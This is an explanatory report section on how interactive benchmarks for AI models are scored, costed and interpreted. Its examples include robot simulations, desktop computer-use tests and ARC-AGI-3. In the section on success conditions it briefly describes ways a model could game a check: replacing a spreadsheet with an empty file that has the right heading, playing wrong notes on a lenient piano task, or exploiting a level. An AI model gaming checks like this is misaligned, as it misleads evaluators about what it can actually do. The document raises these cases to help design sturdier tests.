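Slow replies cause a similar problem. If a game runs at 30 frames per second and a model takes two seconds to answer, the game advances 60 frames. V-MAGE pauses the game until the model answers, which lets researchers compare models on servers of different speeds, but the score doesn't show whether a model could play live. A robot can't always pause its surroundings, and Toropov had to adjust the set-up to allow for GPT-6 Astra's delays.

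### Deciding when an episode has succeeded

In an interactive test, a program can inspect the final state of the world, so nobody has to write a reference answer or compare wordings. The hard part is writing a condition that a model can't meet by unintended means. In AA-Robotics-Sim, a box has to rest on the target shelf with the robot's hands away from it, so holding it there doesn't count. In a plant-watering task, every plant must get at least 60 ml of water with no more than 20% spilled, so a robot can't succeed by pouring water everywhere. The piano task is more lenient, requiring only that the last keys pressed match the melody, so a robot can apparently play wrong notes first and still succeed.

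Computer-use tests apply the same idea to an ordinary desktop. Zheng and colleagues mention OSWorld and Windows Agent Arena as examples that use real operating systems. A model receives a screenshot, replies with a click or typing, and receives the next screenshot. If the task is to rename a spreadsheet column, a checking program should look for the new name and confirm that the data underneath is unchanged. Otherwise a model could pass by replacing the file with an empty one that has the right heading.

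Small errors add up over a task with many clicks. GPT-6 Astra scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a static test of finding the right button. At that rate, it would complete only about 22% (0.927²⁰) of tasks with 20 clicks if every miss made the task fail. Most buttons are probably easier to find than those in ScreenSpot-Pro, and a model can often undo a wrong click, but the static score doesn't measure how well it does so.

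The ARC-AGI-3 team looked for accidental wins by having programs press keys at random, first for up to 50,000 moves and then for a million. Another program mapped the states a player can reach in a level and estimated the chance random play would win. The team's limit was one win in 10,000 tries, though opening levels can be easier because they serve as tutorials. Random play wins the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 tries.

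Random play finds wins that need no skill, but a capable model may find an exploit that a random player never would. The team therefore limited the credit for finishing a level in far fewer actions than people need. This limits how much one strange level can raise the score, but it doesn't reveal whether an exploit exists. Someone has to watch how the best models win to find that out.

### Partial credit and baselines

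Counting only full successes throws away the difference between a robot that drops a plate next to the rack and one that never finds the plate. AA-Robotics-Sim gives each episode up to 100 points:

| Model | Successful episodes out of 100 | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra earned 1,000 points for its 39 failed episodes, or about 26 each. Claude Fable 5.2 earned almost the same for each failure but failed more often, so partial credit narrows the gap between them from 18 points to 13.5. The first column of figures is more relevant for anyone who needs the job finished.

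ARC-AGI-3 also rewards efficiency. If people need h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the level's score is

min(1.15, h/a)²

Squaring makes slow play costly, since a model that takes twice as many actions as people earns 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, and a model can't score more than the weighted share of levels it finished. Here is a made-up game:

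| Level | Weight | People's actions | Model's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 64% |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | not finished | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | not reached | 0% |

The game's score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.64) / 15, or about 23%, even though the model finished three of the five levels.

To limit costs, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions on a level as people need. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level finished that slowly would score only 4%. But a stopped model also can't attempt any later level. Suppose a model matches people on every level of a five-level game except the second, where it takes six times as many actions. It would score 87% without the limit and 7% with it. The limit can therefore give a low score to a player who is slow to grasp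 one rule and then plays well, which is the kind of learner the benchmark is supposed to detect.

Scores like these need a baseline. In V-MAGE, random play earned 11.0% of the average human score. GPT-5, the best model tested, earned 43.4%, about 36% of the way from random play to human play. Qwen2-VL-7B earned 11.4%, barely more than random play. V-MAGE also ranks models by Elo rating, the system used in chess, counting the better of two results on a level as a win. GPT-5 was rated 1,710 and random play 1,426, which on the usual Elo scale would mean that GPT-5 wins about 84% of such comparisons with random play. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

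Testing a scripted player on the same task as a model shows how much ordinary programming can achieve. In Toropov's test, conventional control software succeeded 30% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time. Without that comparison, readers couldn't tell whether 90% reflected a strong model or an easy task.

Human baselines need as much care. V-MAGE's baseline came from five novices who saw the same screenshots and had the same pauses as the models. For ARC-AGI-3, ten members of the public tried each game, and the team kept a game if at least two of them finished it. The common claim that people can solve 100% of the games means only that some people solved each one. OpenAI estimates from the play logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The ARC-AGI-3 team also calculates the human action count for a level only from people who finished it, so the baseline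 reflects fairly good players.

### Where the cost goes

Makers of interactive tests spend little on labelling answers and much more on building worlds, testing them and running models in them. If ten people played each of ARC-AGI-3's 135 games for the full 20 minutes allowed for in the design, they would need 450 hours in total. At the $40 an hour assumed earlier for skilled annotators, this would cost $18,000, plus the cost of testing rejected games.

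ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that one run of the model at maximum effort cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games in that set. The cost per game is roughly 30 times the earlier estimate for writing an MMMU item. Lowering the reasoning effort to medium raised the cost of the run to $48,090, as the model took more actions, and reduced the score from 62.7% to 38.6%.

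Testing on physical robots also requires equipment and staff. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, the robotics company XDOF runs its Ember-0 test on six two-armed workstations. It repeats each of 16 tasks 30 times. The 480 episodes take a full day, and people label the steps, failed grasps and collisions. Model fees for 480 episodes would be about $2,400 at the $5 per episode that Toropov reports.

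Makers of robot benchmarks have begun to automate the building work. Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction*, divide it into five stages:

1. Decide which abilities to test and turn them into tasks.
2. Collect the scenes, objects and recorded movements.
3. Clean and label this material.
4. Assemble the test and define its scores.
5. Run it, find out why systems fail, and correct the earlier stages.

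Building ALFRED, the simulated household mentioned earlier, required goals, written instructions, indoor scenes, demonstrations, and labels for the state of each object. Scripts can fill templates with different objects, and language models can suggest tasks and room layouts. The most automated systems propose a task, build the scene, have a program attempt the task, and revise or discard it if the attempt fails.

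Lai and colleagues argue that automation seldom removes cost and often moves it to checking and maintenance. For example, a simulator update may change how a cup slides, making old and new scores incomparable. Their case is qualitative, since few benchmark papers report hours or budgets. They don't discuss a weakness of filtering tasks with a solver. If the solver can't do a task, the system may discard it as impossible, so the finished test would favour tasks that existing software can do. The same problem arises when one model checks another's labels.

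### Scores in 2026 and the software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, when the best model scored 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But most leading models have two very different scores, depending on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and actions back to the game. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. A provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

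| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 is from ARC Prize's results page, which appears to list each model's higher score. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness but trails it by two points with an adapter.

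OpenAI started the argument about these settings in July. The harness then in use discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. It also deleted the oldest moves when the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth as much output. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that using one standard set-up, without company-specific settings, makes the comparison fair.

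OpenAI has the better case about what customers can expect, because its products keep the reasoning. The standard harness still measures how well a model manages with only the notes it writes. But it doesn't isolate "the model itself", because a model trained to rely on private reasoning will do worse than one that writes good notes.

A memory setting that helps across dozens of unseen games is much better evidence about a model than a harness, or helper software, that contains knowledge of particular games. The foundation hired researchers to write harnesses after seeing three public games, then tried them on the others. In one variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. In another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The people who wrote the harness had in effect solved part of TR87 in advance.

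General-purpose software around a model can also contribute much of the score. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reached 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 contest with a compressed open model on a single graphics card. The system tries short batches of actions to test guesses about the rules, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. Frieder credits the result to a combination of many such design choices, so the score can't be attributed to the model alone.

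Interactive tests can saturate as fast as static ones, and robot scores are also rising quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2% of Ember-0 episodes, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, and was the first model to tie a knot or unfold a T-shirt on that benchmark. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. In November, the best system succeeded in at least four out of five attempts on 43% of their tasks, up from 25% three months earlier, and general language models now rank ahead of every system designed for robot control.

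### Familiar games

A model may also do well because its training data included writing about the game. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed from images alone, but players have written many guides to that 2004 game. The model's win in a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2 is better evidence because the game came out after the model's training data ended, though material about the first Slay the Spire could have helped.

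New games become a weaker test once people have studied them. To show that scores on public games mean little, the ARC Prize Foundation released a program that scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3's 25 public games by replaying human moves. Official scores come from private games, which the team made different from the public ones. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a developer can generate many similar games and train on those. The foundation suspects that something like this, deliberate or not, happened with its earlier static puzzles. In its reasoning on one of them, Gemini 3 referred to colours by ARC's number codes, which the prompt had not mentioned.

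### An interval for 61 successes in 100

GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes in AA-Robotics-Sim look precise, but 100 episodes is a small sample. The formula used earlier for static tests gives a margin of

1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39 / 100) = 0.096

so the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 71%. If we treat the two sets of episodes as independent, the model's lead of 18 points over Claude Fable 5.2 has a margin of about 14 points. The lead is probably real, but it could be as small as four points. The difference between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Sol, 43 successes to 41, is well within the margin.

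The formula fails for single tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all ten piano episodes, and a 100% success rate gives a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval works better for small samples and extreme scores. When all n attempts succeed, its lower limit is n / (n + 3.84), which is 72% for ten out of ten.

The formula also assumes that every episode has the same chance of success, which is far from true here. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every episode of the piano, abacus and conveyor tasks, and every model completed every walking episode. These four tasks account for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. On the remaining five tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 21 of 50 episodes.

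How wide the interval should be depends on the claim. If Artificial Analysis repeated the same ten tasks in new rooms, the score would probably move by no more than about seven points, because half of the tasks are nearly settled one way or the other. But if the claim is about household and factory work in general, the sample is ten tasks, not 100 episodes. The ten success rates have a standard deviation of at least 0.36, and the margin is then about

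2.26 × 0.36 / √10 = 0.26

or 26 points either way. (The multiplier is 2.26 instead of 1.96 because there are only ten tasks.) Adding episodes would hardly help with that, whereas adding tasks would.

### Finding out why an episode failed

A failed episode has more possible causes than a wrong answer, because the model may have misread a picture, misunderstood a rule, forgotten something or planned badly at any step. Researchers can separate these causes by running the same task again with one kind of help at a time:

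| Help | What a large improvement suggests |
|---|---|
| A correct description of the scene at every step | The model had misread the pictures |
| The rules and the goal in writing | It had not worked out how the world behaves |
| Its complete reasoning and history | It had forgotten what it had learned |

If none of these helps much, the problem probably lies in planning or in the controls.

Zheng and colleagues gave models a written description of the game state on easy levels of Pong and Flappy Bird. This improved most models considerably, especially larger ones such as Gemini, so perception had been holding them back. Most still scored far below people. In separate tests of single skills, most models could locate objects in a still frame, but almost none beat random play at tracking a moving object.

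Giving a model the rules is most informative in games that normally hide them, such as ARC-AGI-3, because the improvement would show how much of the difficulty lies in discovering the rules. A tester can also check whether the model understands a rule by asking which moves are legal or what a move will do. In MindTopo's Swap game, such a question would have exposed the false belief that only neighbouring blocks can trade places.

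OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol tested memory and showed a large gain, but more history can also do harm. Zheng and colleagues found that some models kept repeating their earlier reasoning as the picture changed. In Flappy Bird, Qwen2.5-VL-72B changed its reasoning once every 19.3 replies on average, compared with once every 1.6 for GPT-4o. Models that changed their reasoning less often tended to have lower ratings (average correlation −0.72), but this comes from only five models and could be chance.

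These comparisons need many episodes. If a model succeeds about half the time, a researcher needs roughly 100 episodes with the help and 100 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 20 percentage points. Detecting a gain of ten points takes about 390 episodes of each kind. Reading the records of failed episodes takes less work. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays along with the models' written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues labelled 494 of GPT-4o's replies and found that errors of perception, often about direction, were the most common. Such labels can suggest causes, but written reasoning may not reflect what drove a move, so an experiment is still the better way to confirm a cause.

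### When a fixed question is enough

A static test is better when the ability in question needs only one look and one answer. If a test of whether a model can read a pressure gauge made it walk a robot to the gauge first, a fall on the way would count as a reading error. Static tests are also better for measuring small differences. A margin of error of two points at a score of 80% takes about 1,540 independent trials, which would cost $7,700 per model at Toropov's $5 per episode and far less with fixed questions.

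Researchers can also use interactive tests to create static questions. If models keep missing the ball in Pong, a researcher can save screenshots from those episodes and ask thousands of questions about the ball's direction. But testing whether a model can look for missing information, recover from its own mistakes or respond to an opponent requires running interactive episodes.
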